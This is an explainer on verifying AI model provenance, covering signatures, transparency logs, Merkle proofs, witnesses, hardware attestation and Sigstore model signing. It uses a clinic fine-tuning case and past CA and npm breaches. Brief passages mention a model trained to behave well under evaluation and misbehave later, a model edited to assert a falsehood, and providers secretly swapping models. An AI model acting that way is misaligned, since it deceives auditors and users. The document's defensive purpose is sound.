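# Transparency Logs and Hardware Identity for Verifiable AI Provenance

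## Provenance claims and what they must prove

An AI system's provenance is the record of where its parts came from and what people did to them. The parts, called artifacts, include datasets, training code, configuration files, the software that runs the model, and the weights, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A provenance claim is a statement about artifacts, for instance that a company trained certain weights on certain data, or that a certain server is running them now. Most such claims reach the public as plain documentation, such as the "model card" a developer publishes to describe a model. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that readers have to take a model card at face value, because nothing prevents the publisher from lying.

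Transparency logs and hardware identity help outsiders check provenance claims. A transparency log is an append-only list of claims, designed so that others can detect when its operator changes, removes or hides an entry. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, was created in response to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites. Hardware identity relies on a secret key inside a chip, and the chip's maker vouches for that key. A machine with such a chip can sign a report of the software it has loaded.

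Take an invented case. A firm downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may copy) and fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further, on hospital notes so that it can summarise patient records. It does this in a data centre that it rents from another company. It then sells access to a clinic, which sends notes over the network and gets summaries back, and it gives the clinic's auditor a copy of the model files. The clinic asks four questions:

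- Are these the files the firm released?
- Did the firm make them the way it says it did?
- Is this model answering my requests?
- On whose machine does it run?

One of these claims can hold when another fails. The files may be genuine while the account of their training is false. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a provider who lets an auditor certify one model and then deploys another without users being able to tell. The right model could also be running on a machine whose owner copies every patient note it processes.

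### Digests, signatures and certificates

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest. In the example, the auditor computes the digest of the weights file and compares it with the one on the firm's website.

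An intruder who can swap the weights on that website can swap the digest as well. A digital signature solves this problem. The firm generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software combines the private key with the digest to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The auditor can confirm that whoever holds the firm's private key signed exactly this file. A claim with such a signature is called a signed statement, and the party that signs it is called the issuer.

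The auditor still has to know that the public key belongs to the firm. A certificate authority, a company that checks identities, can sign a certificate that binds the key to the firm's registered name. A second authority certifies the first authority's key, and so on up to a root certificate that the auditor's software already contains. The software checks each certificate in this certificate chain with the key from the one above it, and rejects the firm's signature if any check fails. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for transparency logs, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as the standard RFC 9943. The standard requires a log to check the whole chain before it accepts a statement that comes with such a certificate.

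This technology is ordinary, but few model publishers use it. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lets publishers sign their uploads. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found signatures on fewer than 2% of its models.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

People who work on provenance use the word "attestation" in two different senses, and Birkholz and colleagues record both. The first, from a cloud-security guide by the US standards agency NIST, is a process in which hardware stores and signs measurements (digests of the software a machine has loaded), and the requester validates both the signature and the measurements. The second, from the standard ISO/IEC 17000, is a statement that something fulfils specified requirements, which somebody issues after deciding that it does.

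In the example, the rented server's signed report of its loaded software is an attestation in NIST's sense. A letter from the auditor confirming that the firm's training met hospital privacy rules is an attestation in ISO's sense. Trust in the server's report depends on the chip and its maker, while trust in the letter depends on the auditor's competence and honesty, so the two need different names. From here on, "attestation" means only the hardware report, and the auditor's letter is a "signed statement". Writers on software packaging often use "attestation" for a signed record of how a package was produced, even when no special hardware was involved.

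### What a signature leaves open

If the digest matches, the signature verifies and the chain ends at a known root, the auditor knows that someone with the firm's private key signed these bytes at some point.

A dishonest firm can still deceive people in many ways with valid signatures. It can sign one set of weights for the auditor and a different set for the clinic, label both "version 2", and go undetected until the two compare the weights they received. It can also backdate a statement, because the signer types in the date. After an accident in June, for example, the firm can write a safety report, date it March and sign it.

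Denial is a bit harder, because anybody who kept the signed statement can produce it. But if only the firm kept a copy, it can delete it, and if a copy does surface, the firm can claim that a thief signed the statement with its key. Birkholz and colleagues give this as a reason for their design, saying that issuers should not be able to "hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later".

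The statement can also be false. A signature verifies whether or not the statement is true, and a certificate only helps identify who made it. Even that identification can be unreliable. According to Mynavi News' *フィッシングでEV証明書付き偽アプリを配布、Microsoftが新攻撃を確認* (2026), criminals set up a shell company with a website and made-up customer statistics and reviews, then passed the strict identity check for a genuine "extended validation" certificate. They used it to sign fake workplace apps that gave them remote control of victims' computers, and rented the kit out for $300 a month. The issuer revoked the certificate on 6 February, but Windows may have continued to trust programs signed with it.

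An honest signer's identity can also be stolen. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) describes how an attacker sent a malicious file disguised as a screenshot to the support chat of DigiCert, a large certificate authority, and got into two support machines. There the attacker could read the codes customers use to collect certificates that DigiCert has approved but not yet delivered. Once an order is approved, the code is enough to collect the certificate, so the attacker obtained genuine code-signing certificates through several customers' accounts, and malware soon appeared with valid signatures. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and linked 27 of them to the attacker. It learned of 11 of those 27 from outsiders who had noticed the malware. One of the two machines stayed compromised for almost two weeks before anyone found out.

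On 4 August 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a code library with roughly 127 million downloads a week, added malicious code and triggered a release. The attacker didn't need a certificate, because the project's normal automated build signed the package and a record of how it was built. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, an opinion column, points out that this record was accurate, since the malicious package did come from the real repository through the real build process. By the column's count, the worm reached more than 1,280 packages within hours. If an intruder gets into the fine-tuning firm's release account, the clinic will likewise receive a malicious model with a valid signature and an accurate build record.

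### Why nobody can check a model by rebuilding it

A customer who distrusts ordinary software can also read the source code or rebuild the program from it. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare AI training code to source code, training data to the outside components a program depends on, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the program. The comparison helps list the places where an attacker can interfere, but the customer's two options do not work for AI as they do for ordinary software.

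Rebuilding works for software because of reproducible builds, a practice that *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes in detail. Anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Projects such as Debian have worked on this for years, largely because published source code does not protect against a compromised build server unless outsiders can confirm that the program came from that source.

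Rounding normally prevents training from behaving this way. Computers store the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three numbers in a 16-bit format: 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two and then the 1 gives 1. If −65,504 and 1 are added first, the exact sum is −65,503, which the format cannot represent because at that size it has only multiples of 32. The sum rounds back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 gives 0.

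Different chips add numbers in different orders. In another of their examples, a product with only four terms comes out as 0 on an NVIDIA L40S GPU and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100. A training run chains together a huge number of these sums, and the discrepancies can build up into different weights.

Running the same computation twice on the same chip can also give different results, because a GPU's many small processors often add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the guidance page of a widely used training framework, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical random seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generator). Of the four implementations it lists for attention, a core operation in language models, three are non-deterministic by default in the pass that computes how to adjust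 the weights. Users can switch on deterministic versions of many operations, but these are often slower.

*The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, fine-tuned models without fixing the random seed, so nobody can repeat its training bit for bit. It released the resulting adapters, small files of additional weights that fine-tuning produces, and anyone can use them to reproduce every reported analysis exactly. A reader can therefore check what the paper reports about the adapters, but cannot confirm by retraining that the method it describes produced them.

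The evidence supports Hatta's view that AI reproducibility is "difficult but not impossible". He cites researchers who reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly in 2022. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training software that gives each processor on the GPU its own running total in attention, then combines the totals in a fixed order. The company says this makes the software's operations repeatable to the bit with minimal overhead. Huynh and Hardouin, in *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, consider reproducibility "quasi-impossible", though they write for Mithril Security, a startup that builds tools for the problem.

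Other work tries to let an outside auditor check training on hardware that differs from the trainer's. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer logs how it rounded intermediate results, and an auditor with a different NVIDIA GPU uses the log to reproduce identical weights. The experiments went up to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, and Badash and colleagues object that the logs take up a lot of storage. Their own system replays a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor and requires knowing only which GPU did the work. It matched every bit in their tests. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in training, but replaying it exactly is not yet enough to replay a whole run.

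This progress changes very little for the clinic. To rebuild the model, it would need the code, the exact software versions, suitable GPUs, a budget, and the hospital notes, which the firm must not hand over. Repeating the fine-tuning would be fairly cheap, but the firm started from somebody else's open-weight model, and repeating that model's training could be far more expensive. Huynh and Hardouin mention an estimate of $5 million for Llama 65B, a model from 2023. Hatta found that even the most demanding tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which calls for 17 components including the raw training data, does not ensure that a rebuild gives the same weights.

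A programmer can read source code to look for a back door, but a file of weights is a long list of numbers, and no one knows how to find a hidden behaviour by reading them. Huynh and Hardouin's company edited a model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Testing a model catches some hidden behaviours, but only if the tester thinks to ask about them. Aguirre and Millet cite an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to behave well during evaluation and misbehave later.

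Rounding also makes it harder to check which model is answering. The auditor has the files and could run the clinic's requests through them to compare the answers, but a server running the correct model may give slightly different results on different hardware, or on the same hardware when it handles more requests at once. Hatta reports that engineers at Thinking Machines Lab removed the second effect and got identical output from 1,000 runs of a small model, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. Another team's later version reduced the loss to about 34%. Without such measures, a mismatch doesn't prove that the provider switched models, and a provider who did switch to a cheaper one can blame rounding.

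### What a log and a chip add

A public log addresses the problems caused by private statements. If the firm has to log every release, and the clinic and the auditor both check the log, they see the same "version 2", and the firm cannot quietly withdraw it later. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose this for open models and note that honest firms can also monitor the log for signatures in their name that they never made. A log also makes backdating harder because it records when each statement arrived. A report dated March but logged in June would look suspicious, although Birkholz and colleagues caution that the order of entries need not match the order in which issuers signed them.

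The log keeps each registered statement on display with the issuer's signature attached, so anyone who knows that a statement is false can contradict it. Registration does not make a statement true. The log also covers only the statements that issuers register, and an issuer can hold some back. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise against accepting any statement that lacks a receipt, which is the log's signed proof that it has recorded the statement. The proof relies on a data structure called a Merkle tree.

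Hardware ties a claim to an execution, which a log cannot do. The chip in the rented server signs digests of the software as the machine loads it, so the clinic gets evidence about the program running now on a particular chip. This evidence doesn't establish whose building the chip is in. The same method can also substitute for rebuilding. Because nobody can reconstruct a training run afterwards, Aguirre and Millet propose that a security chip record digests of the code, the data and the finished weights during training.

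Each technique is rather weak on its own. A log entry for the firm's weights is not evidence that any server is using them. An attestation from the server gives the clinic a set of digests, but the clinic must compare them with a published record to learn which software they match and who is responsible for it.

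## How a transparency log detects tampering

A browser accepts a website's certificate if any certificate authority it trusts has signed it. In 2011, an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that browsers trusted, and issued certificates for Google, Skype, the CIA and dozens of other names. The security firm Fox-IT counted 531 fraudulent certificates in its interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011).

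DigiNotar spotted 128 of the certificates in a routine check on 19 July and revoked them, then found and revoked more over the following days. In *Operation Black Tulip*, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises the company for not telling its customers or the government at once. One certificate for Google's sites, created on 10 July, stayed valid until 29 August. From early August somebody used it against people in Iran, apparently to read their email. Prins found that browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses had asked DigiNotar whether this certificate was still valid, and more than 99% of those addresses were Iranian. The certificate was discovered because Chrome showed a warning to one user, who posted about it on a Google forum.

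The certificate's serial number was missing from DigiNotar's own records, and somebody had deleted parts of the log files, so the company could not say which certificates it had issued. DigiNotar was bankrupt by the time the final investigation was complete, and according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, even that investigation left open whether some rogue certificates remained unidentified.

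Engineers at Google started work the same year on Certificate Transparency, a system that would publish every web certificate, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published the design in June 2013 as RFC 6962. An authority sends each new certificate to several public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, the authority puts the timestamps into the certificate, and browsers reject certificates that lack them. If this rule had existed in 2011, browsers would have rejected the intruder's certificate unless it was in public logs, where Google could have found it.

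Chrome has applied the rule to all new certificates since April 2018, and desktop Firefox has since February 2025. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs if the certificate is valid for up to 180 days and from three if it is valid for longer, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt and DigiCert all run logs, as do smaller organisations such as Geomys and IPng. Until recently, customers could ask some authorities to keep a certificate out of the logs, but browsers would then show warnings. DigiCert ended that option on 1 June 2026 because Chrome now requires authorities to log all certificates.

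The mathematics below comes from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. The industry never adopted version 2.0 as a whole, but the RFC defines the same tree as the first version, and newer standards for other kinds of log refer to its definition.

### A tree of eight entries

Take a log with eight entries, d0 to d7, and let d7 be the fine-tuning firm's signed statement about version 2 of its model. The operator first hashes every entry to get a leaf. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, the root. This structure is a Merkle tree. With SHA-256 as the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings of bytes, the formulas are:

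```
leaf:  Li = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ di)
node:  N  = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

                    R8
              /            \
           N03              N47
          /    \           /    \
       N01     N23      N45     N67
       / \     / \      / \     / \
      L0 L1   L2 L3    L4 L5   L6 L7
```

N45 is the hash over entries 4 and 5, N03 is the hash over entries 0 to 3, and R8 is the root of the eight-entry tree. Changing one bit of d2 changes L2, which in turn changes N23, N03 and R8. The root is therefore a 32-byte fingerprint of the whole list, including its order.

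The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from inner nodes. Without them, N67 would be the hash of the 64 bytes L6 ‖ L7. A dishonest operator could then claim that those 64 bytes were an entry, because their hash would be in the tree.

The number of entries in a log is rarely a power of two. The rule for n entries is to take the largest power of two smaller than n, put that many entries on the left and the rest on the right, and repeat the split on each side. When this log had six entries, four were on the left and two on the right, so its root was R6 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N45).

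### Proving that an entry is in the log

The clinic holds d7 and the root R8, and wants to know whether d7 is in the log. It doesn't need the other seven entries. The operator sends three hashes, L6, N45 and N03, and the clinic computes:

```
L7  = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ d7)
N67 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ L6  ‖ L7)
N47 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67)
R8  = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N47)
```

If the last line matches the root the clinic already holds, d7 is in the tree. Those three hashes are an inclusion proof. The clinic uses the entry's position to determine which side each hash goes on. Entry 7 is the right-hand child at every level, so each supplied hash goes on the left. To fake a proof for a statement that is not in the log, the operator would have to find hashes that lead from that statement to the same root, which would require two different inputs with the same SHA-256 output.

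### Proving that nothing has changed

Suppose the auditor checked this log earlier, when it had six entries, and kept R6. Now the log has eight. The auditor wants to know that entries 0 to 5 are still there, unchanged and in the same order. The operator sends a consistency proof, which in this case consists of N45, N67 and N03. The auditor computes both roots from them:

```
old root:  R6  = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N45)

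new root:  N47 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67)
           R8  = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N47)
```

Both results have to match. N03 and N45 together cover all six old entries, and the same two values go into both roots. If the operator had replaced d2 after the auditor's first visit, the new tree would contain a different hash over entries 0 to 3. The operator could then send either the old hash, which would give the wrong new root, or the new hash, which would give the wrong old root.

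Inclusion and consistency proofs stay short because the tree gains only one level each time the log doubles in size. An inclusion proof needs about log2(n) hashes for n entries. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, and a consistency proof needs at most one more hash. The log's leaf hashes alone would take up 32 gigabytes.

### Tree heads, promises and receipts

Both calculations end with a comparison against a root hash, so the clinic and the auditor need a root that the operator cannot later disown. The operator therefore regularly signs a short message, called a signed tree head, containing the current time, the number of entries and the root hash. If the operator signs two different roots for the same number of entries, the two signed tree heads are evidence against it that anyone can check with its public key.

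Browsers look for a "signed certificate timestamp", which is weaker than an inclusion proof. Laurie and colleagues define it as the log's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, by convention 24 hours. The designers chose a promise so that authorities could issue certificates without waiting for the log to rebuild its tree. If the operator breaks the promise, the timestamp is evidence against the operator, but only once somebody asks for an inclusion proof and doesn't get one. Even with an honest log, a certificate could be in use for up to twice the promised period before anyone could find it, because the log may also serve a tree head that is one full period old.

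Laurie and colleagues prefer that a website send the log's inclusion proof along with its certificate. If browsers instead asked the log for a proof each time they received a certificate, the log's operator would learn which sites people visit.

For the logs in the coming sections, a receipt contains the proof from the start. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), published in June as RFC 9942, sets out a standard format for such receipts. A receipt for d7 would hold the tree size (8), the position (7), the three hashes and the operator's signature on the root. The standard recommends leaving out the root itself. The clinic then has to compute the root from d7 and the three hashes before it can check the signature, so a careless programmer cannot write software that accepts a valid signature while ignoring a proof that doesn't fit. The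 clinic can check the receipt offline.

One drawback is that a receipt reveals how many entries the log had. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that holds only data breach notices, where each new receipt would reveal how many breaches came before.

### How real logs have failed

On 28 February 2017, an outage at Amazon's storage service stopped the backups of a log owned by the security company Venafi. A server later restarted from the last good backup, which lacked recent entries, and signed a tree head for 90,161 entries that was inconsistent with the history the log had already published. Venafi noticed after about two minutes, restored the right data and signed a new head for 90,167 entries. Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that watches the logs, had collected both heads. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017) reports that the log could not supply a valid consistency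 proof between them and was now serving a different certificate at position 90,160 from the one he had recorded there.

People on the mailing list disagreed about whether to disqualify the log. Ben Laurie, a co-author of the standard, argued against it if the operator could show that the correct tree contained every certificate in the faulty one, only in a different order. He thought that would meet the intent of the system. Ryan Sleevi of the Chromium project answered that the operator of a log in this state might have promised to include a certificate and then dropped it, and outsiders could not tell. Venafi said it had issued no timestamps between the two heads, but nobody else could confirm this. Ayer objected that an operator cannot take back a signature, so every monitor that received the faulty head would raise an alarm forever.

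Ayer had the better argument, and Chrome disqualified the log. The point of a transparency log is that software can check it without relying on the operator's explanation, and an exception for honest accidents would make that explanation necessary again.

A single wrong bit permanently broke another log, Yeti 2022. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor computed the root from the first 65,569,149 entries and got a different value from the one in the signed tree head. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the fault to entry 65,562,066. Ayer took the correct hash of that entry, flipped each bit in turn, and found that one of the results matched the value in the tree. Faulty hardware or a cosmic ray probably caused the error. The operator could not repair the log, because nobody can construct a certificate to match a given wrong hash, and signing a second head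 for the same size would break the rules. Websites were not affected, because their certificates also carried timestamps from other logs.

Ayer counts seven earlier logs that failed, also without consequences for web users. He also mentions a log whose private key was compromised in 2020. Someone with that key could sign timestamps for certificates that were never added to the log. In July 2025, Chrome retired DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log after "unrecoverable errors" (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

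A transparency log can reveal tampering only with the bytes that go into the leaf hash. In August 2025, Cloudflare learned that its new Raio logs had stored incomplete certificate chains for some entries. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, explained that Cloudflare could rewrite the chains because the hashes in the tree do not cover that field. A dishonest operator could rewrite them just as easily, so anyone who designs a log for AI records has to decide which bytes the leaf hash should cover.

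The Venafi and Yeti 2022 cases show that mathematical checks can detect accidental errors, even a single wrong bit in a log of more than 65 million entries. They are weaker evidence about deliberate cheating. Venafi's faulty head went to nine monitors that were checking the log, but a dishonest operator would show a false head only to its victim.

### Split views and witnesses

Suppose the log's operator colludes with the fine-tuning firm. It builds two trees with the same first seven entries, but entry 7 describes one set of weights in the clinic's tree and another in the auditor's. The operator signs a head for each tree. Both readers' inclusion proofs verify, and both trees are consistent with the six-entry tree that everybody saw earlier. As the log grows, the operator can keep extending both trees, and neither reader will ever see a failed proof. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this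 and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until someone adds a further mechanism.

One log operator produced a split view by accident. The timeline on certificate.transparency.dev records that Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority, also used its public log's signing key for a test log, so two different histories had valid signatures from the same key. This became public in May 2016, and Izenpe was removed as a log operator.

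Readers can detect this fraud by comparing tree heads. If the clinic and the auditor each hold a head for eight entries and the roots differ, the operator's signatures on them prove the fraud. If the clinic's head covers eight entries and the auditor's covers twenty, they ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two, and none exists. The operator may refuse and blame a technical fault, but anyone with a full copy of the entries can recompute the roots and show that one doesn't match. A single comparison at any later date can expose the fraud, so the operator has to prevent its two audiences from ever comparing heads. Engineers call this exchange of heads "gossip". Laurie and colleagues leave it undefined, and in practice two strangers who use the same log have no reason to contact each other.

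A witness makes the comparison on everyone's behalf. It stores the last tree head it approved for each log. The operator sends it every new head with a consistency proof. If the proof is valid against the stored head, the witness countersigns the new head and stores it in place of the old one. It never needs to download the entries, so checking takes little work. Once an honest witness has countersigned the clinic's tree at eight entries, it will refuse the auditor's tree, because no consistency proof connects the two.

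Readers then follow a k-of-n rule, accepting a tree head only if at least k of n named witnesses have countersigned it. Suppose f of the witnesses collude with the operator and sign anything. Each of the n − f honest witnesses signs at most one of the two trees, while each colluder signs both, so the operator can collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f countersignatures. It needs k for each tree, or 2k in total, so a split view is possible only if f is at least 2k − n.

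With ten witnesses, the choice of k looks like this:

| Countersignatures required (k of 10) | Colluding witnesses needed for a split view | Absent witnesses that halt the log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

In the top row, where five countersignatures out of ten are enough, the operator can send one tree to five witnesses and a different tree to the other five, and both will get enough countersignatures even if every witness is honest. So k must be more than half of n. A higher k gives more protection, but it also means that fewer offline witnesses are enough to stop readers from accepting a new head.

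The formula assumes the worst case, in which the operator can divide the honest witnesses between the two trees. If all of them have already countersigned the public tree, only colluders will sign the false one, and the operator needs k of them. The formula also assumes that everybody applies the rule. If the log's readers don't check for countersignatures, the operator can send all the honest witnesses the false tree and show the readers a tree that no witness has seen.

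Witnesses have not become part of the web's certificate system. Chrome's policy doesn't require countersignatures on tree heads and relies on having at least two log operators per certificate, so a dishonest authority would need help from both. Chrome's staff also check the logs with a program that tests them almost continuously for availability, certificate inclusion and tree consistency (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Some logs for other purposes do use witnesses. Sigsum, which records signatures on software and other files, lets each verifier specify which witnesses it trusts and how many of them must countersign.

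### Somebody has to read the entries

A witness that countersigns a tree head has checked that the log has only grown, without examining its entries. A tree containing a fraudulent certificate for google.com therefore passes the same consistency check as one without it, and the fraudulent certificate has a valid inclusion proof.

Monitors find bad entries. A monitor fetches the latest tree head, checks its signature, downloads every entry added since its last check, and confirms that those entries produce the new root. It also compares each entry with a list of items its owner wants to track, such as all certificates for the owner's domain names. In April 2016 Facebook announced that it had caught a breach of its own internal rules this way, and in September 2017 the logs exposed thousands of certificates that Symantec, then a major authority, should not have issued.

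A fraudulent entry can do harm even though it is public if no monitor is checking for the name it uses. Laurie and colleagues warn that a timestamp gives the rightful owner some time to react but doesn't guarantee protection, because the log may not have been checked or the authority may refuse to revoke the certificate.

Recognizing a false entry also requires knowledge that only some people have. Google can spot a certificate it didn't order, and the fine-tuning firm can spot a release it didn't sign. But if the firm itself registers a false account of how it trained the model, a monitor has nothing to compare the entry with. Only someone who knows what really happened, such as a former employee, would see that it is wrong.

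### Logs made of static files

The volume of entries is also a problem. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in one day than existed in total in 2013, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). Its logs of the original design kept their entries in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each and cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud fees. Monitors that tried to read every entry could overload a database. When operators limited the rate of requests to prevent this, monitors fell behind, which could delay the detection of fraudulent certificates.

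In the original design, the log's server computed a separate answer to each request for a proof. In 2023, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed a design in which the operator cuts the tree into tiles, which are ordinary files with up to 256 hashes or 256 entries each. The reader downloads a few tiles and assembles the proof itself. A full tile never changes, so any web server or storage service can serve it, and caches can keep it. A tile of 256 hashes spans eight levels of the tree, so four layers of tiles are enough for a billion entries.

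The new design also shortens the wait between a log's timestamp and proof that the entry is in the tree. A tile-based log holds each submission briefly, adds it to the tree with others that arrived at about the same time, and only then returns the timestamp, which includes the entry's final position. A browser or monitor can use that position to fetch an inclusion proof immediately. Logs of the original design returned the timestamp first and had a day to add the entry, and Aas notes that several important logs missed that deadline. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* sets a one-minute limit for tile-based logs.

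Let's Encrypt stopped writing to its old logs on 30 November 2025 and now runs only tile-based ones. Chrome at first required every certificate to have at least one timestamp from a log of the original design, in case the new software had bugs. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025. By then, three operators had tile-based logs that Chrome accepted. Chrome's current policy no longer includes the requirement. Apple still had it in April 2026, according to an engineer at the certificate authority Sectigo in a reply to Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*.

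Valsorda's figures from that month show that Let's Encrypt was the only large authority that spread its certificates evenly over the available logs. The others mostly used the older logs of Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. In the same discussion John Schanck, who works on the system that tells Firefox which certificates have been revoked, wrote that his software was having trouble keeping up with several of the older logs. Certificates that appear only in those logs reach Firefox's list late or not at all.

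## Recording claims about models and datasets

The kind of log that holds website certificates can also hold signed statements about AI models. The fine-tuning firm's simplest useful statement is that certain files make up version 2 of its model. It could sign this statement with Sigstore, a free set of signing services for open-source software. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace Sigstore to the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, in which intruders planted a back door in a widely used network-management program while the company was building it. In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a tool that signs models with Sigstore. The tool's file format is called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), after the Open Source Security Foundation.

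### Signing a model with Sigstore

A model usually comes as a folder of files: the weights, often split into several parts, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model works with. The signing tool computes a digest of every file and lists the results in a manifest. For the firm's model, with invented and shortened digests, the manifest might contain:

```
config.json                         5f1c09...
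model-00001-of-00002.safetensors    a83e77...
model-00002-of-00002.safetensors    09d7b2...
tokenizer.json                      c4b21e...
```

The firm signs the manifest once, and that signature covers all the files together. If it signed each file separately, somebody could combine the weights of version 2 with the configuration of version 1, and every signature would still verify. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason why older signing methods suit models badly. A manifest also saves work for users who need only some of the files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that model hubs often offer the same weights in several formats, and a user can check just the one they downloaded.

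Hashing takes most of the time for large models. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the tool on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. Llama 3.1 8B, a 30 GB folder, took 1.05 seconds to hash and 1.48 seconds in total. Llama 3.1 405B, at 2,276 GB, took 32 minutes, of which signing and logging took only 0.6 seconds. The larger model was disproportionately slow because it didn't fit in the server's memory, so the disk became the bottleneck. The tool can split large files into 1 GB chunks, hash the chunks in parallel on many processors, and then hash the list of results.

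With older methods, the firm would now sign the manifest with a private key that it has to protect for years. Sigstore uses a login instead. It relies on OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons, and works as follows:

1. An employee logs in to a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The provider returns a token, which is a short signed message naming the account.
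2. The tool generates a new key pair and signs the account name with the private key, which proves that it holds that key.
3. The tool sends the token, the public key and this signature to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks them and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the account, typically for ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest. Nobody needs the private key after that, so the tool can throw it away.
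5. The tool sends the signature, the certificate and the digest of what it signed to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof.
6. The tool saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in a single file, `model.sig`, which the firm publishes next to the model.

A thief who obtains the private key an hour later can't use it to make a valid signature, because the certificate has expired. The firm's signature stays valid because the log entry includes a time, and verifiers check that this time falls within the certificate's ten minutes. Without a trusted record of the time, a verifier couldn't tell a genuine signature from one that a thief made later with the same key.

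OMS also accepts ordinary long-lived keys and certificates. In that case `model.sig` contains the public key or certificate chain, and the signer doesn't have to put anything in a log.

### Checking the signature

The clinic's auditor downloads the folder and `model.sig`. The auditor must also tell the tool which account should have signed the model and which login provider should have confirmed that account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows both as inputs to the verification command.

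The tool checks that the certificate comes from Fulcio and names the expected account and provider. It then checks the log entry, the time and the signature on the manifest. Finally, it hashes the files in the folder and compares the results with the manifest. The auditor can do all this offline. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that everything except the hashing took about 6 milliseconds.

In Red Hat's walkthrough, readers use their own account to sign Granite 3.2 2B, an IBM model. After they delete its configuration file, the next verification fails with the message "Signature mismatch". A signature means little, however, unless the user knows who should have made it. When readers enter their own account as the expected signer of the intact model, the tool prints "Verification succeeded". This confirms that the account signed these files, but it is no evidence that IBM released them.

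CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights before publication. It also recommends verifying the signature just before the software loads the model into memory, because someone could alter the files after the download. According to Google, the signature protects users only if nobody has compromised the computers that trained the model.

A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe to open. Some models come in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. CoSAI suggests that organisations ban pickle files by policy, whoever signed them.

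### What the identity means

Fulcio confirms that somebody logged in to an account. It does not check who that person is, whether they work for the firm, or whether they are honest. If the account belongs to an automated build workflow, the certificate names the workflow. A signature from a workflow shows that the workflow ran, but an intruder may have started it, as in the keyv attack.

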